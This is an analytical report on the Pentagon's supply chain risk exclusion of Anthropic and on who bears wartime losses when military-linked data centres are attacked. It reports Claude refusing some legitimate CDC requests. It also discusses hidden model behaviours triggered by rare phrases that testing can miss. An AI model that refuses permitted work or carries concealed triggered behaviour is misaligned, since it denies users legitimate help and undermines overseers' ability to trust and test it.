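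The problem may extend beyond AI. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the international law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, gives the example of a logistics company that will not send employees into a war zone without enough protection. It also raises the case of a cloud provider that threatens to cut off a government customer for not paying its bills. Either company could disrupt an operation without hostile intent.

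The secretary must still find that exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure is reasonably available. These conditions protect suppliers only if judges closely examine whether they were met. According to Steptoe, the D.C. Circuit asked whether Hegseth's determination was reasonable and resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour.

Lin, applying § 3252's similar condition, found no sign that the Pentagon had seriously considered any milder measure. It could simply have stopped buying Claude, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the transition. The government replied that ending its purchases would not have kept Claude out of the products that contractors supply. That is a reasonable concern, but Michael did not mention it in the memo justifying the designation.

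### What a supplier can do to a deployed model

Michael's four-page memo, dated 2 March, was the government's only risk analysis. In it he warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". If he is right, Anthropic has a power like that of SpaceX, which can cut off or slow Starlink terminals while soldiers are using them.

Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot alter Claude, shut it down or see what users ask after handing the model over to the Pentagon or a contractor. The government did not rebut this evidence. The model does not change by itself. To change its behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new version, which the Pentagon tests before deciding whether to install it. The government's lawyers later told Lin that real-time access was not the department's "true concern".

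The remaining concern was what Anthropic might build into a model before delivery. Two incidents made this seem plausible to the D.C. Circuit. In one, in 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. The refusals show that a developer's safeguards can obstruct legitimate government work. But the agency was using the commercial version of Claude, not the one for national security users, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem.

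The other incident involved a military operation overseas, which media reports identified as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. Michael said that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the operation while talking to a software supplier. In its summary of the appeals ruling, Steptoe goes further and writes that Anthropic asserted that a potential operation would break its terms. Lin found no evidence that the company had tried to stop anything, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection. The executive may only have been asking a question, but an officer planning the next operation could wonder whether Anthropic would object.

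Michael also said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders wanted the Pentagon to call them in real time for permission to cross one of the company's limits. Lin treated this as an offer to make exceptions. The military objection is stronger here than in either incident, because a commander under missile attack cannot wait for a company executive to answer the phone.

The two courts also differed over how Anthropic's restrictions work. Lin stressed that the limits on surveillance and weapons were contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The D.C. Circuit stressed that the company trains Claude to refuse tasks. Both can be correct, because training may lead a model to refuse a request even if nobody has programmed it to enforce the contract. The contract would not stop Claude from answering a forbidden request, though Anthropic might sue afterwards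 or decline to supply the next version.

Testing can reveal unwanted refusals, but it can miss rare ones. If a model wrongly refuses one in every 1,000 requests of a certain kind, a test with 500 such requests has about a 61% chance of missing the problem (0.999 to the power of 500), and a test with 3,000 has about a 5% chance. A hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a rare phrase would be even harder to find, because testers might never use the phrase.

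The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the unpredictability of AI models does not explain why it excluded only Anthropic. The government instead cited a lack of trust in the company. According to Lawfare, it feared undisclosed guardrails based on Anthropic's private view of morality.

That fear has some basis, since a company with strong views about how armies should use AI has a motive to build those views into its product. But Anthropic had stated its limits openly, which should make them easier to plan around than undisclosed limits. The Pentagon could reduce the risk from any supplier by keeping two models in service and testing each new version on real requests from its officers.

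### Retaliation or a failed negotiation

The American constitution forbids the government from punishing a company for criticising it. Both courts accepted that Anthropic had spoken on a matter of public concern and that the government had acted against the company, but they disagreed about whether the speech was the reason.

Lin relied heavily on the government's own words. Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY", and Hegseth accused it of "a master class in arrogance". Michael wrote that the risk had increased partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

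She also thought the government had not behaved as if it feared sabotage. Three days before announcing the designation, Hegseth had considered declaring Anthropic essential to national security. Michael was still pursuing a contract the day after the determination. In April, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model for finding software flaws.

The paperwork supported the same conclusion. Michael finished his memo one business day after Hegseth announced the result. He had also negotiated against Anthropic, and Pentagon regulations assign the risk assessment to a different official. In a 17 March declaration, he said Anthropic would probably alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation, but a week later he discussed only the risk from new versions.

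The D.C. Circuit found "no causal connection" between Anthropic's speech and the exclusion. In its view, the Pentagon excluded the company for refusing a contract term it considered essential, and was entitled to do so. The majority excused the lack of advance notice because the war with Iran began within days. It was not troubled that the Pentagon kept using Claude. This seems fair, because a military can distrust a product and still need months to replace it.

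The timing does not show which explanation is right, because Amodei refused the terms in his public statement on 26 February. Two days earlier, Hegseth had threatened to designate Anthropic if it rejected the terms, which suggests that accepting them would have prevented the designation. But the government's lawyers later told Lin that the department feared secret changes to Claude regardless of its contractual rights, so on their account accepting the terms might not have prevented it.

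Anthropic's refusal alone cannot explain how broad the first measures were. The Pentagon could have protected its own systems without forbidding its contractors all business with Anthropic, and Trump's order even covered agencies for health and housing finance, so these measures look like punishment. The D.C. Circuit had to rule only on the narrower § 4713 exclusion, which the contract dispute explains more plausibly. Anthropic might therefore have lost its Pentagon work even if it had refused in private, though its public criticism probably made the penalty harsher. A supplier that had quietly refused the same terms would be a useful comparison, but no such case is public.

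### Contractors, revenue and rival suppliers

The exclusion also affects companies that have no dispute with the Pentagon. Contractors whose contracts contain certain standard clauses from the 2018 law may have to find out where they use Anthropic's products in government work, report it, and stop if the Pentagon tells them to. If told to stop, a contractor that uses Claude to write software for the Pentagon would need another tool. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says it is less clear whether these requirements cover administrative work outside the contract, such as a company's own accounts.

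By mid-October the Pentagon had still not posted a formal exclusion order on the government's contracting website. Steptoe says it must do so to apply the exclusion broadly. The department had also suggested that contractors could not use Claude on certain systems, even for work outside their contracts. Steptoe thinks this restriction may go beyond what the law allows.

Many businesses reacted before the courts ruled. More than 100 corporate customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and trade associations described "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen". One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract stopped using Claude for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency.

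Anthropic told Lin that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers by 50 to 100% and its total revenue for 2026 by "multiple billions of dollars". No court has awarded it damages. Anthropic's estimate assumed that all the measures would stay in force, but Lin suspended the broadest of them on 26 March.

Anthropic's later success suggests that the damage was bearable. On 19 November the company listed its shares on the Nasdaq and raised $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised in a listing, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The shares closed 17% above the offer price. The Pentagon agreement had been worth at most $200 million, about 0.25% of the money raised. Even so, Anthropic might have grown faster without the exclusion.

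The next day Michael said on CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk, and that its terms forbid weapons development and battlefield management, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His claim about weapons development conflicts with RedState's account of the appeals case, which says that Anthropic had allowed the military to use Claude for that purpose. Michael may have meant the commercial terms that apply to contractors. He said that the Pentagon no longer used Claude for "war activities", which does not rule out other uses.

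Rival companies now accept the "any lawful use" clause, which Hegseth ordered in January, before the exclusion. The exclusion made the clause harder to resist, because a supplier that refuses may now lose both its own contract and subcontracting work on other companies' Pentagon contracts. OpenAI and Google both signed agreements that allow lawful uses, with weaker limits than Anthropic wanted. Thirty-eight employees of large AI companies told Lin that the measures would also discourage experts from openly debating the dangers of AI.

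### A threat from the customer

Anthropic's military work was certainly the reason for this dispute, because the Pentagon gave its reasons in writing and there would have been no terms to argue about without a military contract. It is uncertain how much of the Pentagon's response was due to the company's refusal and how much to its public criticism.

The Pentagon treated Anthropic more severely than Microsoft, whose use of engineers in China had given a foreign intelligence service a possible route into Pentagon systems. Microsoft received only a letter of concern. Anthropic had given no foreign state access to anything, but the Pentagon excluded it under a law that also covers saboteurs. One difference is that Microsoft promised to change its practice within days, while Anthropic would not give up its two limits. The severity of the Pentagon's response seems to have depended more on whether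 the supplier complied than on how exposed the systems were.

Being useful gave Anthropic little protection. On 24 February, Hegseth also threatened to declare the company either so important that it could not be allowed to refuse, or too dangerous to use. An enemy can bomb a supplier's data centre or steal its designs, but the supplier's own government can order its agencies to stop buying from it and tell its contractors to do the same. Anthropic could survive this because most of its customers were outside these groups. A smaller company that depended on defence contracts might have had to accept the terms or close.

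## Who protects these firms and who pays for their losses

No court has awarded Anthropic damages for its exclusion, and a company that loses a building to an enemy missile may find it just as hard to recover its money. Suppose an American company owns a $1 billion data centre in Bahrain that serves mostly civilian customers but also runs some work for the US military. A state at war with the United States destroys the data centre with a missile.

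At the Wall Street Journal's estimate of $50 billion per gigawatt, $1 billion buys an AI data centre of only about 20 megawatts. DroneXL's *The $30,000 Drones That Cost Amazon $150 Million* (2026) puts construction costs at around $12 million per megawatt, excluding equipment. The building would therefore account for roughly $240 million of a $1 billion loss, and chips and other equipment for most of the rest.

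### Property insurance

The owner would turn first to its property insurance. Most commercial property policies exclude damage from "hostile or warlike action" by a government, according to Hart Energy (2026). The exclusion applies whatever the government's reason for attacking, so proving that the missile was unrelated to its military work would not help the owner. *Insuring the unpredictable* (2026), a guide from the law firm Covington, notes that some policies have no war exclusion or only a narrow one.

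According to Hart Energy, policyholders in Gulf states that are not parties to the war can also argue that the damage came from a spillover of regional aggression, not from a warlike action against them. This argument seems weak in the example, because a government fired the missile and chose the building.

An owner can buy separate war cover, usually called political violence or war-on-land insurance. A policy against terrorism and sabotage is not enough to cover war damage. Hindustan Times' *Insurance That Covered Terror, Not War, Leaves Companies Rushing for Cover* reports that the Fairmont the Palm hotel in Dubai, which caught fire early in the war, had terrorism cover but had not paid extra for war cover. Many Gulf businesses had dropped war cover in recent years because they trusted the region's reputation for calm.

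Insurers raised their prices sharply in 2026 and offered much less cover. According to Joe Peiser of the insurance broker Aon, quoted in *The cost of 'war insurance' in the Gulf has risen 1,900%* (Hoffman, 2026), a $100 million policy that cost $250,000 a year before the war cost $5 million by early April. Developers had been able to buy up to $3 billion of cover for one data centre, but Peiser thought the limit was now probably $100 million.

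If premiums rise in proportion to cover, the owner could have insured the full $1 billion before the war for about $2.5 million a year. In April it would have paid $5 million a year for $100 million of cover, leaving the other $900 million uninsured. At that price, 20 years of premiums equal the full payout, so the policy makes sense mainly for an owner who expects an attack within that time or could not survive an uninsured loss. An S&P analyst quoted by Hindustan Times put the price of insuring Gulf property even higher, at 6% to 8% of its value a year.

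Insurers had reason to limit their exposure to a single site. Peiser put insured losses from four years of war in Ukraine at about $750 million, less than the value of this data centre. Owners who had bought war cover before the fighting were better off, because insurers could not raise the price until those policies expired. Peiser estimated that $50 billion of such cover was active in the Middle East.

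Insurance cover is also scarce in peacetime. *Data center values outstrip insurance capacity as AI build-out accelerates* (Rosanes, 2026) reported in November that up to half the value of a very large data centre campus may be uninsured.

Businesses that relied on the data centre would also have trouble claiming. Business interruption insurance replaces lost income, but it often pays only after physical damage, and a bank whose payment app fails may have suffered no physical damage itself. Wood (2026) found in *The data center risk that rarely triggers a damage-based policy* that three financial regulators had each given a different answer on this risk, and that none had settled who pays when a data centre goes offline.

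### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is unlikely to cover a state's missile strike on a data centre, since standard cyber policies also exclude war damage. The insurance would be relevant if the state instead disabled the data centre with data-wiping malware.

Older war exclusions were open to dispute. In 2017, NotPetya, destructive malware that Western governments blamed on Russia, spread around the world. The drug maker Merck and the food company Mondelez claimed on their insurance. Their insurers cited war exclusions, and both disputes ended in settlements, according to Forrester's *When Cyber Insurance Meets Cyber War, Coverage Becomes Conditional*.

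Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, then told its insurers to tighten their wording. Since 31 March 2023, new standalone cyber policies there have had to exclude losses from war, according to Browne Jacobson's *State backed cyber attacks*. They must also exclude state-backed attacks that significantly impair a state's ability to function or its security capabilities. Lloyd's feared that one such attack could produce claims from many customers at once. It updated the requirements in a bulletin by its chief underwriting officer, *State backed cyber attack wordings* (Turk, 2024).

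Military work makes this exclusion more likely to apply. An insurer will struggle to show that a wiper impaired a state's security by shutting down a data centre that serves only shops, but it has a much better argument if the data centre also stores a military headquarters' maps and messages. The question could be hard to settle in a case like the Viasat attack, where accounts of the military effect differed so much that an insurer and its customer could each have quoted one that supported their case.

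The insurer must also show that a state was responsible. Western governments took about 11 weeks to blame Russia publicly for the Viasat attack and published little of their evidence.

It is not clear how often insurers will use the exclusion. In its undated guide *Cyber insurance*, the broker Lockton said it knew of no cyber claim that an insurer had refused because of a war exclusion. That may change because, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, many insurers adopted more restrictive wording on cyber risks, war and state-backed hostile activity in 2026. Others saw a business opportunity, and Insurance Day's *Cyber underwriters remain confident in war exclusions* reports that policies expressly covering cyber war are coming to market.

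### Customers' contracts

Customers who lost data or income might seek compensation from the data centre's owner. A force majeure clause, which excuses a company from performing a contract in extraordinary events, usually blocks such claims. AWS's standard customer agreement, as updated in June 2026, excuses failures due to causes beyond the company's reasonable control, including war.

The agreement would limit customers' claims even without that clause. AWS accepts no liability for the value of customers' data, their lost profits or the service being unavailable, apart from any service credits it has promised. It caps other claims at what the customer paid for the affected service in the previous 12 months. A customer who paid $10,000 a month and lost records worth $5 million could recover at most $120,000, and would probably recover nothing if a missile strike caused the loss.

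AWS makes customers responsible for backing up their data. It also promises not to move data out of the regions a customer has chosen unless the law requires it. Customers want that promise because many have to keep their data in a particular country, but it also prevents AWS from simply moving everyone's files to safety when a war begins.

Amazon reportedly gave customers $150 million in credits after the Gulf strikes. Given these terms, it probably did so more for commercial reasons than out of legal duty. Despite DroneXL's title, the credits are a poor measure of Amazon's own loss because they exclude the cost of replacing buildings and equipment.

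A supplier's military customers may have stronger rights than its civilian ones. Hickey and colleagues warn that some US government contracts require suppliers to keep "mission-essential functions" going during a crisis, which may rule out a force majeure defence. DLT's *Amazon EULA*, a software reseller's set of terms, goes further and deletes the manufacturer's force majeure clauses. A supplier that accepts terms like these needs a second site ready before the war, because if it loses its building and can't keep the service running, it may also owe damages.

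A vaguely worded clause is also risky. If a contract excuses only unforeseeable events, a customer can argue that anyone building in the Gulf after March 2026 could have foreseen an attack. Courts look at whether the company took reasonable steps to limit the disruption, so a company without a contingency plan would have a weaker defence.

### Claims against the host state

An investment treaty lets a foreign company bring a claim before an international tribunal against the country where it has invested. The United States has such a treaty with Bahrain. Leeds Beckett University's *Investor Compensation for Amazon Data Centre Strikes in the Iran War* (2026) explains why a claim under that treaty would probably not compensate Amazon for the data centre.

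Under Article 4, Bahrain owes compensation for war losses only if its own forces or authorities requisitioned the property, or destroyed it when the situation did not require it. For other war losses, including damage from an enemy missile, Bahrain need only treat American investors as well as it treats its own companies and those of other countries. If Bahrain compensated Batelco for the damaged building at Askar, for example, Amazon could demand comparable treatment for the equipment it kept there.

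Many treaties also promise investors "full protection and security", which requires the host country to take reasonable care to protect them. The owner could argue that Bahrain left an obvious target undefended. But reasonable care does not require stopping every missile, and Bahrain could reply that the owner increased the danger by taking on military work. Hickey and colleagues add that national security exceptions may limit any claim during active fighting.

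If the data centre were in the UAE, the owner would not have even these rights, because the United States has no investment treaty with that country. Their 2004 trade and investment agreement does not protect investors. A company choosing between the two host countries might therefore compare treaty protection as well as electricity prices, though even the better treaty is a poor substitute for insurance.

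### Indemnity from the US government

The military customer could agree to bear the loss. The American law Public Law 85-804 allows the Pentagon to promise to repay a contractor for certain losses from risks that it defines in the contract as "unusually hazardous". The standard indemnity clause can cover the contractor's own property as well as claims by other people. It covers only what insurance does not pay, and excludes lost profit.

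This is the only one of the five routes that could pay for most of the $1 billion, but few cloud contracts are likely to qualify. The Pentagon must agree to the indemnity and define the risk, and officials have little reason to accept such a large liability for a service they buy much as any other customer would. The AWS agreement, for example, offers its services to the US government as "commercial services", with the same rights and restrictions that generally apply to them.

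Even with an indemnity, whether the owner is paid could depend on the attacker's motive. If the contract covers attacks that result from the military work, the owner has to show that this work was why the building was attacked. Iran's statement about Amazon's support for the enemy's military would help the owner show this, while Rezaei's later remarks about the heart of the American economy would help the government refuse to pay. To avoid this problem, a company could ask for an indemnity that covers any wartime attack on a named building, regardless of motive.

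Without an indemnity, the owner in the example would recover perhaps $100 million if it had bought war cover in 2026, and nothing if it had not. Its shareholders would bear the rest of its loss, and customers would pay for their own lost data and business.

### What governments offer instead

Governments give technology companies more help with preventing attacks than with covering the losses. The NSA shares information about hackers with defence contractors and offers some of them free security services. In the months before and after the March strikes, the NSA and CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, repeatedly warned that Iranian state hackers were targeting critical infrastructure. Such warnings can help a company find an intruder in its networks, but they gave no protection against drones.

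Data centres generally have no air defences of their own to intercept missiles. UNIDIR notes that the largest are the size of small cities, which makes them hard to hide and extremely expensive to defend. A host state with limited interceptors also has to choose whether to protect a data centre, an airport or a power station. A military air defence battery is a lawful target, so placing one beside a data centre to protect it could also attract attacks.

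Governments can step in when insurers withdraw. Insurance Business' *The Iran War's hidden insurance crisis* describes a $20 billion government-backed reinsurance facility that shares insurers' losses and was set up to get oil tankers moving through the Strait of Hormuz again. A similar facility for data centres would make cover easier to buy, but it would also expose taxpayers to a risk that some of the world's richest companies chose to take.

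Satellite companies in the US Space Force's Commercial Augmentation Space Reserve agree in peacetime to the terms on which they will give the military extra or priority service in a crisis. The reserve is modeled on an older arrangement under which American airlines lend aircraft in wartime. Those airlines can get war-risk insurance from the government under a law written for aviation, but the Space Force started its reserve without an equivalent for satellites. In its commercial space strategy, the Pentagon promised only to examine gaps in private insurance and when the government might fill them.

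A reserve contract could still prevent some disputes by stating who may restrict a service and how much notice they must give. An army would then be less exposed to unexplained limits like the one on Ukraine's SpaceX terminals in October 2026. But membership in the reserve may also increase the danger to a satellite. The legal definition of a military objective includes an object's "purpose", which lawyers usually read as its intended future use. An enemy could argue that a satellite already promised to the Space Force for the current war meets that part of the definition even before it carries any military messages.

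### Security rules for contractors

The Pentagon also requires its suppliers to protect themselves. Under its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification programme, companies that handle sensitive but unclassified defence information must show that they meet security standards. Some may assess themselves, while others need an outside assessor. These checks could catch weak passwords or missing updates, but they protect the government's information and do little to protect a company's buildings or civilian customers.

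The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which also restricted the use of engineers in China, extends this approach to AI. It requires the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it buys and to include that framework in its contracting rules. The framework must address theft, tampering, supply chain weaknesses and risks from staff. It covers model weights, source code and training data, the assets that a foreign intelligence service would most want.

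The act leaves much of the detail to the Pentagon. One existing guide is a scale from the research organisation RAND that sets out five levels of security for model weights. A demanding standard would make theft harder, but only a few companies could afford to meet it, so the armed forces would depend on even fewer suppliers. Suppliers that fall short could lose contracts even without the exclusion laws that the Pentagon used against Anthropic.

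### Separating military from civilian systems

Companies can reduce the danger to civilian customers by keeping military and civilian work in separate buildings. If the data centre in the example had carried only civilian work, and the enemy had no good reason to expect that to change, it would not have been a military objective. If states' duty to protect civilians from attacks turns out to require this separation, companies may have to do it whether or not it saves them money.

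Hickey and colleagues describe two ways for a company to separate military work from civilian work. It can tag military work with labels that its software recognises, or run that work on separate equipment. Tagging is cheaper, but the two kinds of work can still share equipment, so a missile could destroy both. The researchers caution that full separation may not be feasible for many companies at present, especially when a government buys the same commercial product as other customers.

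Military and civilian systems that run in different places can still share electricity, water, fibre-optic cables and staff, according to the consultancy BCG. An enemy that attacked a shared power station to stop the military work could cut off the civilian systems too.

The cost of separation depends on how much work has to move. Suppose that a tenth of the $1 billion data centre's capacity, worth $100 million, serves the military. If a small separate site costs 50% more for the same capacity and needs an identical back-up, the company would spend $300 million, or $200 million more than before. With these invented figures, separation would make financial sense only if it reduced the chance of losing the main building by at least 20 percentage points.

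Keeping military and civilian data in separate buildings might not make an attack on the civilian ones much less likely. Separation takes away the attacker's legal justification, but an attacker who wants to damage the American economy will not spare a building because it holds only civilian data. Iran threatened companies with little obvious military role.

The main objection to separating military from civilian computing is that it makes military targets easier to identify. When the two share data centres, an enemy may not know which building to hit, and has to weigh the harm to hospitals and banks before hitting any of them. A data centre used only by the armed forces is a clear target with few civilians to consider.

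This is a real disadvantage for the armed forces, but a poor reason to keep the systems together, because doing so amounts to using civilian customers as cover, usually without telling them. The armed forces can also protect dedicated systems in ways that would be impractical for a whole commercial campus, by building underground or spreading the work over several small sites. BCG recommends keeping most work in large, cheap data centres and moving only the systems that must survive an attack to separate, dispersed ones.

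### Dispersing sites and publishing limits

Dispersal also helps civilian customers if the sites can work independently. BCG warns that companies often centralise the tools they need for recovery, such as the system that checks staff logins. If those tools are in the damaged region, engineers may have working computers elsewhere but no way to log in and start them. BCG advises companies to keep emergency credentials and printed instructions, and to practise switching regions.

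Smaller sites are also easier to insure. Ten data centres worth $100 million each would each fit under the limit Peiser described in April, if insurers were willing to cover all ten. Insuring them at April's price would still cost $50 million a year, and ten small sites cost more to build and run than one large one.

Publishing limits on military use costs much less. Hickey and colleagues suggest that companies state which uses they will not support and teach employees how their work and public remarks might look to an enemy. A clear statement that engineers do not help select targets could support the engineers' claim to civilian protection. But an enemy need not believe it, and Anthropic's experience shows that a customer may punish a supplier for setting limits.

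### The digital emblem and the industry framework

The International Committee of the Red Cross is developing a digital emblem that would mark protected computer systems as the red cross marks ambulances. Software can read the emblem, and cryptography protects it against forgery. A military hacker who came across a hospital's server could check the emblem and learn that the law protects the server. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, chartered a working group on the idea in July 2025, and a prototype deployment followed in July 2026.

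The emblem is for hospitals, certain humanitarian organisations and others with special legal protection, so an ordinary commercial data centre would not qualify. If a hospital rented space in the data centre in the example, the emblem could identify the hospital's systems but would not protect the building from a missile. It also works only against attackers who want to obey the law. It might still help them avoid a mistake, because military hackers may not know whose server they have entered.

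UNIDIR and the UN human rights office have begun work on a Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain, a set of voluntary guidelines that UNIDIR wants to write with companies and governments. UNIDIR also wants governments and suppliers to agree on who should assess and reduce the risks to data centres. At present, each can assume that the other is responsible.

Voluntary guidelines for companies would not bind the state that fires the missile, and neither initiative includes a way to pay for the damage. The owner of the $1 billion data centre could follow the framework in full and host systems for a hospital that displays the emblem, but still have to pay to rebuild after an attack.
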